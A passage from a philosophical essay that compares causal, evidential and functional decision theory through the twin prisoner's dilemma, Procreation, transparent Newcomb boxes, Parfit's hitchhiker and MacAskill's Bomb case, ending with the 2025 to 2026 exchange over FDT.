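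The tickle defense has a better chance against a predictor who can be wrong. Suppose he relies on a brain scan that classifies people as payers or refusers, and the homeowner has seen her result. Whatever she does now, the letter means that her house is sound if the scan classified her as a payer, and that she has termites if it classified her as a refuser. So EDT recommends refusing in both cases.

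This answer works only for people who know what the predictor knew about them. Like the original tickle defense, it also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

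## The twin prisoner's dilemma

An agent's choice can be correlated with what she receives even if nobody predicts it. It is enough that somebody else reasons as she does. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who must each cooperate or defect. They sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but each knows that the other will weigh the same considerations in the same way. Each wants as much money as possible for herself. A player's winnings are:

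| | Her twin cooperates | Her twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

David Lewis showed in 1979 that the twin prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. A player gets $1,000,000 if her twin cooperates, and she can add $1,000 by defecting. The million corresponds to the opaque box and the $1,000 to the transparent one. But the dilemma has no predictor who rewards irrational people, so defectors cannot blame their smaller payoffs on one. They can still say that less money was available to them, since a defector's twin defects too.

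CDT recommends defecting, because a player's choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Two followers of CDT therefore leave with $1,000 each. EDT recommends cooperating, because a player who cooperates should expect her twin to do the same. With these payoffs, EDT favors cooperation as long as the probability that the twins choose alike is above 50.05 percent. FDT also recommends cooperating, because it treats both choices as the result of one procedure.

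### Changing one twin or both

The result of a test by outcomes depends on how many of the twins the tester changes. Suppose she can replace the rule by which a twin chooses. One twin then wins these amounts:

| What the tester changes | New rule: cooperate | New rule: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Both twins' rule | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Only her rule, and her twin cooperates | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
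| Only her rule, and her twin defects | $0 | $1,000 |

Cooperation is better by $999,000 if the tester changes both twins together, but defection is better by $1,000 if she changes one and leaves the other alone. People can accept both figures and still disagree about which change is more like what an agent does when she makes up her mind.

In Schwarz's version, the twins face prison sentences and can confess or remain silent. He agrees that people who remain silent fare better, since their twins remain silent too. But he answers that the agent decides for only one person, so he thinks the right question is what one twin should do, and that she should confess.

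The answer may also depend on where the twins came from. Suppose a machine copies a woman on Monday, and she and her copy play on Friday. If she follows CDT and hears about the game on Sunday, she should become someone who cooperates with her copy, because the copy will inherit that disposition. If she hears about it on Tuesday, she should defect, because nothing she does after the copying affects the copy's choice.

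This is a problem for Greene's method, which tests theories from the time an agent could first adopt one. The original could have adopted a theory before Monday, so assigning her one changes both players, and she does better by cooperating. Because the copy did not exist before Monday, assigning her a theory changes only her, and she does better by defecting. The method therefore seems to favor opposite choices for two people who reason in exactly the same way. The problem is smaller if neither knows which of them is the original, because the method then favors cooperating for any player who thinks there is more than a 0.1 percent chance that she is the original.

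MacAskill's claim that a disposition can be good even when it leads to the wrong act is not much help here either. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that being a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma can be good because people may play repeatedly, their past conduct may affect their later opportunities, and others may be able to tell what they are like. None of this applies to twins who play once in separate rooms. Once both twins exist, CDT recommends against both the cooperative disposition and the cooperative act.

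A defender of FDT can reply that a tester who changes only one twin has changed the problem, because the two players no longer share a procedure. Defecting does earn $1,000 more in the changed problem, but as Topper points out, FDT itself recommends defecting against a player who does not share one's procedure.

### One procedure in two rooms

Under FDT, a player reasons that she and her twin are going through the same reasoning, so either both will cooperate and she will get $1,000,000, or both will defect and she will get $1,000. She therefore cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference from CDT with Charles Peirce's distinction between a type and its tokens. For example, the word "the" is a type, and each printed "the" is a token of it. Under CDT, the player considers changing only one token, her own act, while under FDT she considers changing the type, which also changes her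 twin's act.

A follower of FDT doesn't believe that any signal passes between the rooms, and the twins don't need a common origin. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, one perhaps built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. Both would show the same sum despite having no shared history. If two strangers had arrived at the same decision theory independently, a tester couldn't change them both by altering a single earlier event and would have to intervene in each room separately.

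Yudkowsky and Soares also use the calculators against the argument that defecting is better whatever the twin does. This argument assumes that one player's act can change while the other's stays fixed, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They add that each theory has its own way of imagining a different choice, and so its own idea of when one option is better in every case. Under FDT's version, if a player switches from cooperating to defecting, her twin switches too, and she gets $999,000 less.

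Schwarz denies that CDT involves anything impossible. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box in Newcomb's problem, he imagines that her decision function yields one-boxing, not that it yields two-boxing while she takes one box.

This is a good answer in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may be wrong. It is harder to give when the twins are perfect copies in a deterministic world and receive exactly the same inputs. If one cooperates and the other defects, the same function has given two results for the same input. A defender of CDT can imagine a small event in one player's brain going differently, so that the two are briefly no longer perfect copies. Under CDT, she must still judge cooperation or defection by this event, which is possible but which she is certain will not happen.

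### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

FDT has a similar problem. A follower of FDT has to ask what would happen if her procedure yielded cooperation or if it yielded defection. But a function's output for a particular input is a mathematical fact. If the procedure yields cooperation, supposing that it yields defection is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions, and they call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

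They regard it as a technical gap. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. The agent's questions are also narrow, such as how a prediction of her act would change if her procedure gave a different result. In their formal version, they avoid the issue by giving the agent a diagram that already shows what depends on the procedure's output.

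The comparison with mathematicians works best while a player has not yet worked out what her decision procedure will output. But people who know FDT well can be nearly certain that they will cooperate with a twin, and they still have to evaluate defecting. They are more like mathematicians who ask what would be true if an established theorem were false.

Schwarz raises three worries about such questions. The first comes from proofs by contradiction, in which mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows from it. Because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, if FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million, and that it holds a round square.

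His second worry is that the supposition would make the agent's probabilities incoherent. She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic when she makes it, since otherwise she could not calculate anything. But basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so she would be certain of some claims without being certain of what follows from them, which the rules of probability forbid. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT fits a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximization from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs. Joyce's theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something.

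The third worry is that a claim about a function is not limited to one time and place. Philosophers have reasonably good models for supposing that a particular event went differently, but not for supposing that a general truth was different. Suppose that FDT gave a different output for the twin dilemma. Schwarz asks whether we can assume that its outputs for all other problems would stay the same. If we can't, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

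MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion by trying to picture the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, in which nothing has any value. Picturing that world does not help someone predict what her twin will do.

Schwarz wonders why anyone would choose such a supposition. A player could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who cooperates, which is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related proposal, in which an agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They answer that in Newcomb's problem she would also have to imagine the predictor responding to the new function, so she would still need a rule for what else changes. Likewise, a twin who supposes that she is a cooperator has not yet supposed anything about the other twin. She gets FDT's answer if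 she adds that the other twin is still like her, and CDT's answer if she adds that the other twin is unchanged. So avoiding the mathematical falsehood does not settle which comparison she should make.

### When two agents run the same procedure

The two-twin comparison also assumes that there is a fact about whether two agents share a procedure. MacAskill denied this, using the example of the foreign calculator, which shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator would not. He argued that whether the two calculators run the same procedure depends on how people interpret the symbols.

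This argument is weakest for perfect copies. If two players are physically identical and receive the same inputs, they run the same procedure under any interpretation, provided the same interpretation is applied to both. The argument is stronger when the twins are only similar, because they may share a procedure under a rough description of their reasoning but not under a detailed one, and FDT has no rule for how detailed the description should be.

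Another of MacAskill's objections to FDT applies even when the twins are perfect copies. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if someone can match its physical states to the algorithm's steps, so a single process may run many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match a player's decision procedure, then under FDT she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different choice. This could change the value of her options for reasons unrelated to her twin.

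Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, replies in the comments that other theories have these problems too. For example, he thinks it is seriously difficult to apply EDT to a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. In his view, FDT is at least an attempt to address such problems directly. This is a fair point, but applying CDT doesn't require knowing which algorithm the other player runs.

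### Control over a copy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the twin dilemma shows that CDT is wrong, whatever the right theory turns out to be. He imagines an agent who is a deterministic computer program, and a perfect copy of her far away that receives the same inputs. Each has a whiteboard. If she wants a sentence to appear on the copy's whiteboard, she only has to write it on hers. This works even if the rooms are too far apart for light to carry a message between them in time. She could not make the two whiteboards differ, even if somebody offered her ten million dollars to do it.

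Carlsmith concludes that the agent controls what her copy does in the sense that matters for choosing, although she causes nothing in the other room. He distinguishes this from changing what the copy does, since the other whiteboard doesn't show one sentence and then switch to hers. The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point in 1991 and called the relation "quasi-causation". In his example, a person with a perfect clone kills a bird with a stone and thereby ensures that the clone kills one too.

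He also objects to the numbers that CDT uses. If a player is 99 percent sure that her copy will defect, CDT assigns an expected value of $10,000 to cooperating and $11,000 to defecting. But if she cooperates, her copy will too, so she should expect $1,000,000 from cooperating, not $10,000.

A defender of CDT can answer that the $10,000 measures what cooperating would bring about, given what the agent now believes about the copy, and is not a forecast of what cooperators receive. The defender can also reject the word "control". Carlsmith compares the pair to one film playing on two screens, and neither screen controls the other. On this view, the players match because they received the same program, which is a common cause like any other.

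Carlsmith's best argument is that only joint cooperation and joint defection are possible, so it is a mistake to consider any other outcome. But if the program is deterministic and is going to defect, joint cooperation is impossible too. Anyone who deliberates in such a world has to consider something that cannot happen, so the impossibility of a mixed outcome isn't enough reason to ignore it. Carlsmith still has to explain why an agent should imagine the program's output changing in both rooms instead of in one.

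He would also cooperate with an imperfect copy, such as one wearing a red hat while he wears a blue one, as long as their choices remained strongly correlated. He admits that the feeling of control is weaker here. Two slightly different players who experimented with play money would soon stop matching each other, even if they chose alike when the stakes were real.

A case raised in the comments on Schwarz's essay troubled even Schwarz. Three pilots fly a plane by majority vote. They have the same data, reason from it in the same way, and know this about each other. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them, in which case it may be better to land early. One pilot's vote makes a difference only if the other two disagree, which will happen only if something has gone wrong. Under CDT, it therefore seems that each pilot should vote to land, and the plane never reaches its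 destination. Under EDT, each should vote to continue, which is intuitively the right choice. Schwarz calls the result perplexing "at first glance" and notes that such a case would be relatively easy to set up.

His proposal is to change what agents want instead of how they reason. Twins who each cared about the other's money as much as their own would cooperate under CDT. But the proposal doesn't help two selfish players who are already in their rooms, or the pilots, who already want the same thing.

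### A father who faced the same choice

Schwarz's Procreation case uses a shared decision procedure to object to FDT. A man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would much rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father might well not have had him. FDT therefore recommends that he have children.

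Suppose a happy life without children is worth 100 to him, a miserable life with them 60, and not existing 0. Suppose also that he is 90 percent sure his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Under FDT, having children is worth 60 and not having them is worth only 0.1 × 100 = 10, because there is a 90 percent chance that he would never have been born. CDT and EDT both take his existence as given, so they compare 100 with 60 and recommend that he remain childless.

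A reader replied in 2019 that the family line could never have started. If the man had children only because his own existence depended on the same decision by his father, his father must have had the same reason, and so must his grandfather. The line must have a first ancestor whose existence did not depend on such a decision. That ancestor would have chosen to be happy and childless, so none of his descendants would exist to face the problem. Another reader argued in 2022 that if the father had faced the choice as described, he would have decided against having children.

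Schwarz answered the first reader that he meant the correlation to be only probable, and the second that the man merely has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. This is enough to make the case possible. Suppose that the first man in the line was born by accident, but has the same evidence about his father as everyone after him. He follows FDT and has a son because he falsely believes that his father faced the same choice. His son believes the same about his own father, and is right. Over ten generations, nine of the men are right, which fits their confidence of 90 percent.

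The two comparisons from the twin dilemma now return. If one of these men abandons FDT and everyone before him stays the same, he gets 100 instead of 60. If FDT's advice changes for the whole family, the results are:

| FDT's advice | First man | Each of the next nine | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have children | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Do not have children | 100 | 0 (never born) | 10 |

In another comment from 2022, a reader complained that Schwarz gives followers of CDT better options. In this case, a follower of CDT can choose between a good life and a miserable one, while a follower of FDT can choose only between a miserable life and none. On this view, the comparison would be even only if every man's father had followed the same theory as his son. But then followers of CDT would rarely be born into this situation, since their fathers would have had no children. *Contra Heighn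 Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, one essay in a long exchange over FDT, insists that being rational sometimes leaves an agent worse off in a world rigged against the rational. The essay criticizes FDT, but a defender of FDT could make the same point about Procreation.

Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in this case. The average in the last column is 1, but it counts nine people who would never be born as scoring 0 each, and the man deciding already knows that he was born.

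## Transparent boxes and the bomb

The man in Schwarz's Procreation case knows that he was born, yet FDT has him choose as if that were still undecided. A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, raises the same issue more simply. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Otherwise, Box B is empty. The predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and the agent sees what is in both boxes before she chooses.

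Suppose she sees the million. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because she then gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. EDT agrees this time. In the original problem, taking one box was good news about the opaque box, but someone who can see the million needs no news about it. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even while she is looking at the million. (If box B is empty, all three theories recommend taking the $1,000.)

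Under FDT, she asks what her procedure should yield when she sees a full box. If it yields one-boxing, the box is full 99 percent of the time and she takes the million. The rest of the time she finds it empty and takes the $1,000. If it yields two-boxing, these frequencies are reversed:

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers (FDT) | $1,000,000 (99% of the time) | $1,000 (1%) | $990,010 |
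| Two-boxers (CDT and EDT) | $1,001,000 (1%) | $1,000 (99%) | $11,000 |

Two-boxers do at least as well in each of the first two columns, but one-boxers do far better overall. The smoking lesion produced a similar reversal, but here the agent's way of choosing influences what is in the box, whereas nobody's way of choosing influenced the lesion. Comparing only people who see the same contents therefore leaves out the main benefit of being a one-boxer. Leaving out that benefit makes sense in a test of acts, but a test of dispositions should include it.

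Schwarz agrees that almost everyone who takes one box gets the million and that most people who take both leave with $1,000. He still considers the one-boxers irrational, because taking both boxes guarantees each of them $1,000 more.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that followers of CDT and EDT would commit to one-boxing if they had advance notice. Followers of EDT would even pay for a blindfold, since they foresee that looking into the box will cost them money. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a theory can lead people to expect harm from true information.

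They also compare the problem to Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Once the hitchhiker is safe, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. If she knows she would keep it, she cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves her to die. FDT recommends paying. Being rescued corresponds to finding the million, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000 in box A.

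Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these philosophers are reacting to how vividly each story presents the money or the danger, or to the feeling that the hitchhiker owes the driver something. If so, the hitchhiker case supports FDT less than it seems to. Someone who pays out of gratitude has a reason to pay that does not come from FDT, and that reason does not apply to the boxes because she owes the predictor no gratitude.

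### Fred's cups

Gallow uses a smaller game to ask whether people who see different things can be compared. In an earlier round of the game show, each contestant faced two transparent cups. The right cup held $10. The left cup held $100 if the program had predicted that the contestant would take only that cup, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Erica and Chloe found their left cups empty. Fred found $100 in his and took only that cup.

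Erica agrees that Fred should have taken the $10 as well. Chloe points out that he still ended up richer than Erica, so if wealth is evidence of rationality, Erica should count Fred's wealth as evidence that he was rational.

Erica answers with an argument that Gallow takes from Arif Ahmed. Wealth is evidence only among people who face the same choice, which requires the same options, evidence, relevant probabilities and desires. Fred saw $100 and Erica saw an empty cup, so they did not face the same choice. If they had, she would have left with $10 more than Fred. Repeating the game doesn't help Chloe's case, because even if Fred keeps finding $100 over a long run, Erica never faces any of those choices.

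This reply protects CDT as well as EDT when the contents are visible. Among people who see the $100, those who take both cups leave with $110 and those who take one leave with $100. But the reply does not protect CDT in the original Newcomb problem, where all contestants see the same closed box and one-boxers leave with more money.

Chloe tries to extend the reply to that case. She argues that if it is unfair to compare Erica with Fred, it is also unfair to compare Chloe with Erica, who more often had a million in front of her. This repeats the complaint about unequal opportunities. Erica's definition of the same choice does not support it, because that definition is based on what each person knows, and neither Chloe nor Erica could see the money. Chloe needs a definition based on how much money is there. With transparent cups, the two definitions give the same result, because everybody knows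 how much money is there.

A defender of FDT would reject both definitions. If the program is reliable, Fred probably saw $100 because he is someone who leaves the $10. Comparing him only with other people who saw $100 leaves out the advantage he got from this disposition.

### The bomb

Followers of FDT usually leave the transparent boxes with a million dollars. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which one of them fares much worse. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her and put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, or nothing there if it took Left. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left.

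The agent has a happy life, is the only person left in the universe and will never again face a choice that somebody has predicted. She therefore has no reputation to protect and no future predictor to influence.

CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left. If her procedure yielded Left, it would also have yielded Left in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100.

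Let L be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. Before she looks into the boxes, the expected losses are approximately:

$$\text{disposed to take Left: } 10^{-24}\times L, \qquad \text{disposed to take Right: } \$100$$

Before she sees the bomb, Left has a lower expected cost than Right unless L, the dollar loss she considers as bad as burning to death, is greater than $10^{26}$ dollars. If L is $10 million, the expected cost of Left is $10^{-17}$ dollars. Once she sees the bomb, Left costs her L and Right costs $100, so Right is better for anyone who would pay more than $100 to avoid burning to death.

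Out of a trillion trillion agents disposed to take Left, about one will find a bomb and burn to death, and the others will pay nothing. Out of the same number disposed to take Right, nearly all will find a bomb and pay $100. So almost everyone who sees the bomb takes Right and survives. Counting only those agents reverses the ranking, as counting only the people who got the letter did in the termite case. But refusing to pay does the homeowner no harm, whereas taking Left after seeing the bomb kills the agent.

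### What the simulated agent saw

These figures assume that the predictor simulated how the agent would respond to a visible bomb. MacAskill's description leaves out what the simulated agent saw, and one commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that FDT's advice depends on this detail.

Suppose the simulated agent saw no bomb. She would take Left, since it was free and safe, so the predictor would normally leave Left empty. If the real agent then sees a bomb there, the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes. The prediction did not depend on how the agent responds to a bomb, so FDT recommends Right, as the other theories do.

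Suppose instead that the simulated agent saw a bomb too. The real agent then can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she cares only about herself, she can reason that her choice won't matter to her if she is simulated, because the simulation ends as soon as she chooses. If she is real, Left will burn her. So she should take Right. But updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, rules out this reasoning because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". An agent who follows UDT has to care about her copies as much as about herself.

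Another commenter replies that even a selfish person would want to bind herself, before opening her eyes, to take Left. The first commenter agrees, but adds that she could still say Right is rational because she never bound herself. He admits he does not know how to answer her.

A third possibility is that the predictor tried to show the simulated agent whatever the real one would see. That is circular, because what the real agent sees depends on the prediction. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues more generally that a note can be informative only if the predictor works out what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. The simplest fix is a rule like the one for the transparent boxes, under which the predictor plants a bomb if and only if she expects the agent to take Right on seeing one. FDT then recommends Left, and the agent need not wonder whether she is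 simulated, because the predictor might have made the forecast some other way.

### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill rejects Left because it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the utility of each option should choose the option that gives her the most utility. He thinks every plausible decision theory must satisfy it. One could object that nobody should ever be completely certain of a fact about the world. He answers that an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle would cover people who are almost certain.

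The principle rules out any theory on which an agent should give up a guaranteed gain for the sake of a situation she already knows she is not in. EDT satisfies this principle as well as CDT, so one commenter's suggestion that it does little more than judge FDT by the standard of CDT is not quite right.

But Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids some choices that many people find sensible. The hitchhiker at the cash machine is certain that she is safe and that paying will cost her $1,000, so the principle forbids her to pay. Another commenter describes a bet on a fair coin, in which the agent gains $2 if she wins and owes $1 if she loses. She can back out after losing, but a good predictor pays her winnings only if he expects that she would have paid her losses. If he is always right, people who would pay gain an average of 50 cents a toss, while people who would back out gain nothing. Once the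 agent has lost, she knows that paying will cost her $1, so Guaranteed Payoffs forbids it.

MacAskill can accept these results because he holds that it may be right to be a person who pays even though paying is the wrong act. The examples show what defenders of the principle must accept, but they refute it only for someone already convinced that the hitchhiker should pay.

### Scoring a policy from the prior

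In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski argues that a decision problem should come with a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. The construction gives the probability of each situation an agent might face. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation, and Demski scores the policy by its expected utility under these prior probabilities. MacAskill's story begins with the bomb already in view, but it also gives the predictor's error rate. Demski takes the error rate to imply that the agent could have seen something other than the bomb, and he includes those other possibilities in the score.

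He compares this to a game drawn as a tree. We can judge a plan by how well it does from the root, or we can also require it to be the best plan from every later point that the player could reach. In Bomb, a plan to take Left is best from the root. CDT requires the best choice at each later point, so it recommends Right once the bomb is visible.

If the predictor never made mistakes, a person disposed to take Left could never face a bomb. Demski counts this in favor of the policy of taking Left, which prevents the bad situation from arising. In MacAskill's case, such a person can face the bomb only because the predictor has a tiny error rate.

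Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. Another commenter compares it to calling people foolish for boarding a plane that later crashed. But the gambler and the passengers have nothing left to decide, whereas the agent can still take Right. She is more like a gambler who can withdraw her stake after seeing the dice. If nobody would bet with people who withdraw their stakes, she has a good reason to want to be someone who doesn't. It is less clear that this gives her a reason not to withdraw once she has lost.

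FDT's recommendation in Bomb also depends on how the choice arose. Demski accepts that FDT treats Bomb very differently from a plain choice between a bomb and a $100 fee, while CDT and EDT treat the two choices as the same. An FDT agent who doesn't know how she came to face the boxes therefore needs to assign probabilities to the possible explanations. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for her as losing $10 million, and that before looking she thinks the story about the predictor might be false, in which case Left always contains a bomb. If she gives this a probability greater than about 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from Left is more than $100, and FDT recommends Right.

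One commenter gives the same advice because the agent is more likely to have false information about the predictor than to have met such a rare mistake. That would almost certainly be true of a real person, but it does not answer MacAskill, because he can stipulate that the agent does not doubt her information.

Another commenter thinks the case relies on people's general difficulty with tiny probabilities and terrible outcomes. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, and their refusal has nothing to do with FDT. The commenter proposes replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. With an error rate of 1 percent, people disposed to take Left lose an average of $10 and people disposed to take Right lose an average of $99. FDT then recommends taking Left even when the agent can see that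 it will cost her $1,000 instead of $100. That still looks like a mistake, though it is much less shocking than burning to death, so the objection doesn't depend entirely on the bomb.

### Avocado or hummus

MacAskill has a second objection to scoring choices from the prior. Suppose someone once thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. By her prior, an avocado sandwich has the higher expected utility, but she should obviously choose hummus.

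Demski replies that the agent uses her prior to score whole policies, and that a policy can make her choice depend on what she has learned. Suppose she initially thought she was 70 percent likely to prefer avocado to hummus, and that a sandwich is worth 10 to her if it is her favorite and 6 if it is not. Always taking avocado has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, while tasting both and taking her favorite has an expected value of 10. So even by her prior, she should choose hummus after finding that she likes it better.

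This answers the objection. People who follow the best policy usually do use what they learn, and in the sandwich case that policy gives the same advice as CDT and EDT. The advice differs in Bomb because her response to the bomb influences, in FDT's sense, whether there is a bomb, whereas the choice of sandwiches available to her doesn't depend on a prediction of what she would do if she liked hummus.

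### The exchange of 2025 and 2026

The argument over Bomb has continued. An essay from August 2025 claimed in its title that critiques of FDT "often stem from confusion about Newcomblike problems". "Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong", a June 2026 reply by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that FDT usually gives no definite advice, because there is no fact about what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output. Where the advice does seem clear, as in Bomb, the essay calls it terrible.

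The essay also describes a new case in which everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9 percent accurate wakes the agent only if he expects her to painfully cut off her own leg thirty years later. It is now thirty years since she woke. FDT recommends cutting off the leg, because people disposed to do so nearly always wake up and others hardly ever do.

In one respect this case is harder for defenders of FDT than Bomb. In Bomb, they can say that a follower of FDT almost never finds a bomb in Left, but a follower who wakes up owing a leg is in the situation her policy normally produces. The hitchhiker is in the same position when she reaches the city and owes $1,000. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay because her policy saved her life has to explain why the sleeper should keep her leg, or accept that she should give it up.

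*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* appeared a few days later and responds to both of the critics' charges. To avoid the problem of impossible suppositions, an agent starts from CDT's choice. She then looks for good evidence that a process in the world matches her decision-making once its inputs and outputs are translated into hers. A simulation of her can match in this way, but a gene that is merely common among one-boxers cannot. She departs from CDT only if she expects to gain by choosing for herself and the matching process together.

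The essay explains Bomb by comparing it to ransomware. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. Attacking a company that refuses to pay takes effort and carries legal risk, so he attacks only if he predicts that the company will pay. He therefore attacks companies that would refuse only by mistake. Encrypting the data corresponds to planting the bomb, and paying corresponds to taking Right. The essay concludes that critics of FDT judge the branch in which the agent finds herself, while its defenders judge the policy as a whole, and that the word "rational" does not settle who is correct.

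This explains how a good policy can require a disastrous act, but the manager whose company has lost its data still has to decide whether to pay. Game theorists have long disagreed about whether to honor a commitment that is no longer worthwhile, so the comparison connects Bomb to an older dispute without resolving it.

A proposal from July 2026 would separate the two sides by treating FDT and similar theories as theories of commitment instead of theories of decision. Everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance can be useful, for example by committing to refuse blackmail. Under the proposal, people should make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment acts as FDT recommends, but she does not have to call each act rational. In front of the bomb, she could admit that taking Left is irrational and still take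 it out of loyalty to her earlier self. On this view, whether a human being could do this is a question for psychology.

The proposal settles the dispute about predictions not yet made. CDT also recommends committing before the predictor makes a prediction, so both sides can endorse the commitment and disagree only about what to call the act that follows. If the commitment makes the agent unable to take Right, she has nothing left to decide when she sees the bomb.

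The proposal mostly restates the dispute over Bomb in different terms. The predictor died long ago, so no commitment the agent makes now can affect whether there is a bomb. By CDT's standard, her commitment should exclude his prediction, just as a CDT agent who rewrites her own decision procedure excludes predictions made before the rewrite. The proposal treats the general commitment as good by definition, but a commitment that would have been worth making before the prediction may not be worth making afterward. The proposal's defense is that hardly anyone has been predicted in such detail before making the commitment. That is true of ordinary people, but MacAskill's agent is an exception by stipulation. If she can still take Right, she has to decide whether to act on a commitment she did not make in time. She should take Left under Demski's way of scoring policies and Right under Guaranteed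 Payoffs, whether or not FDT is called a decision theory.
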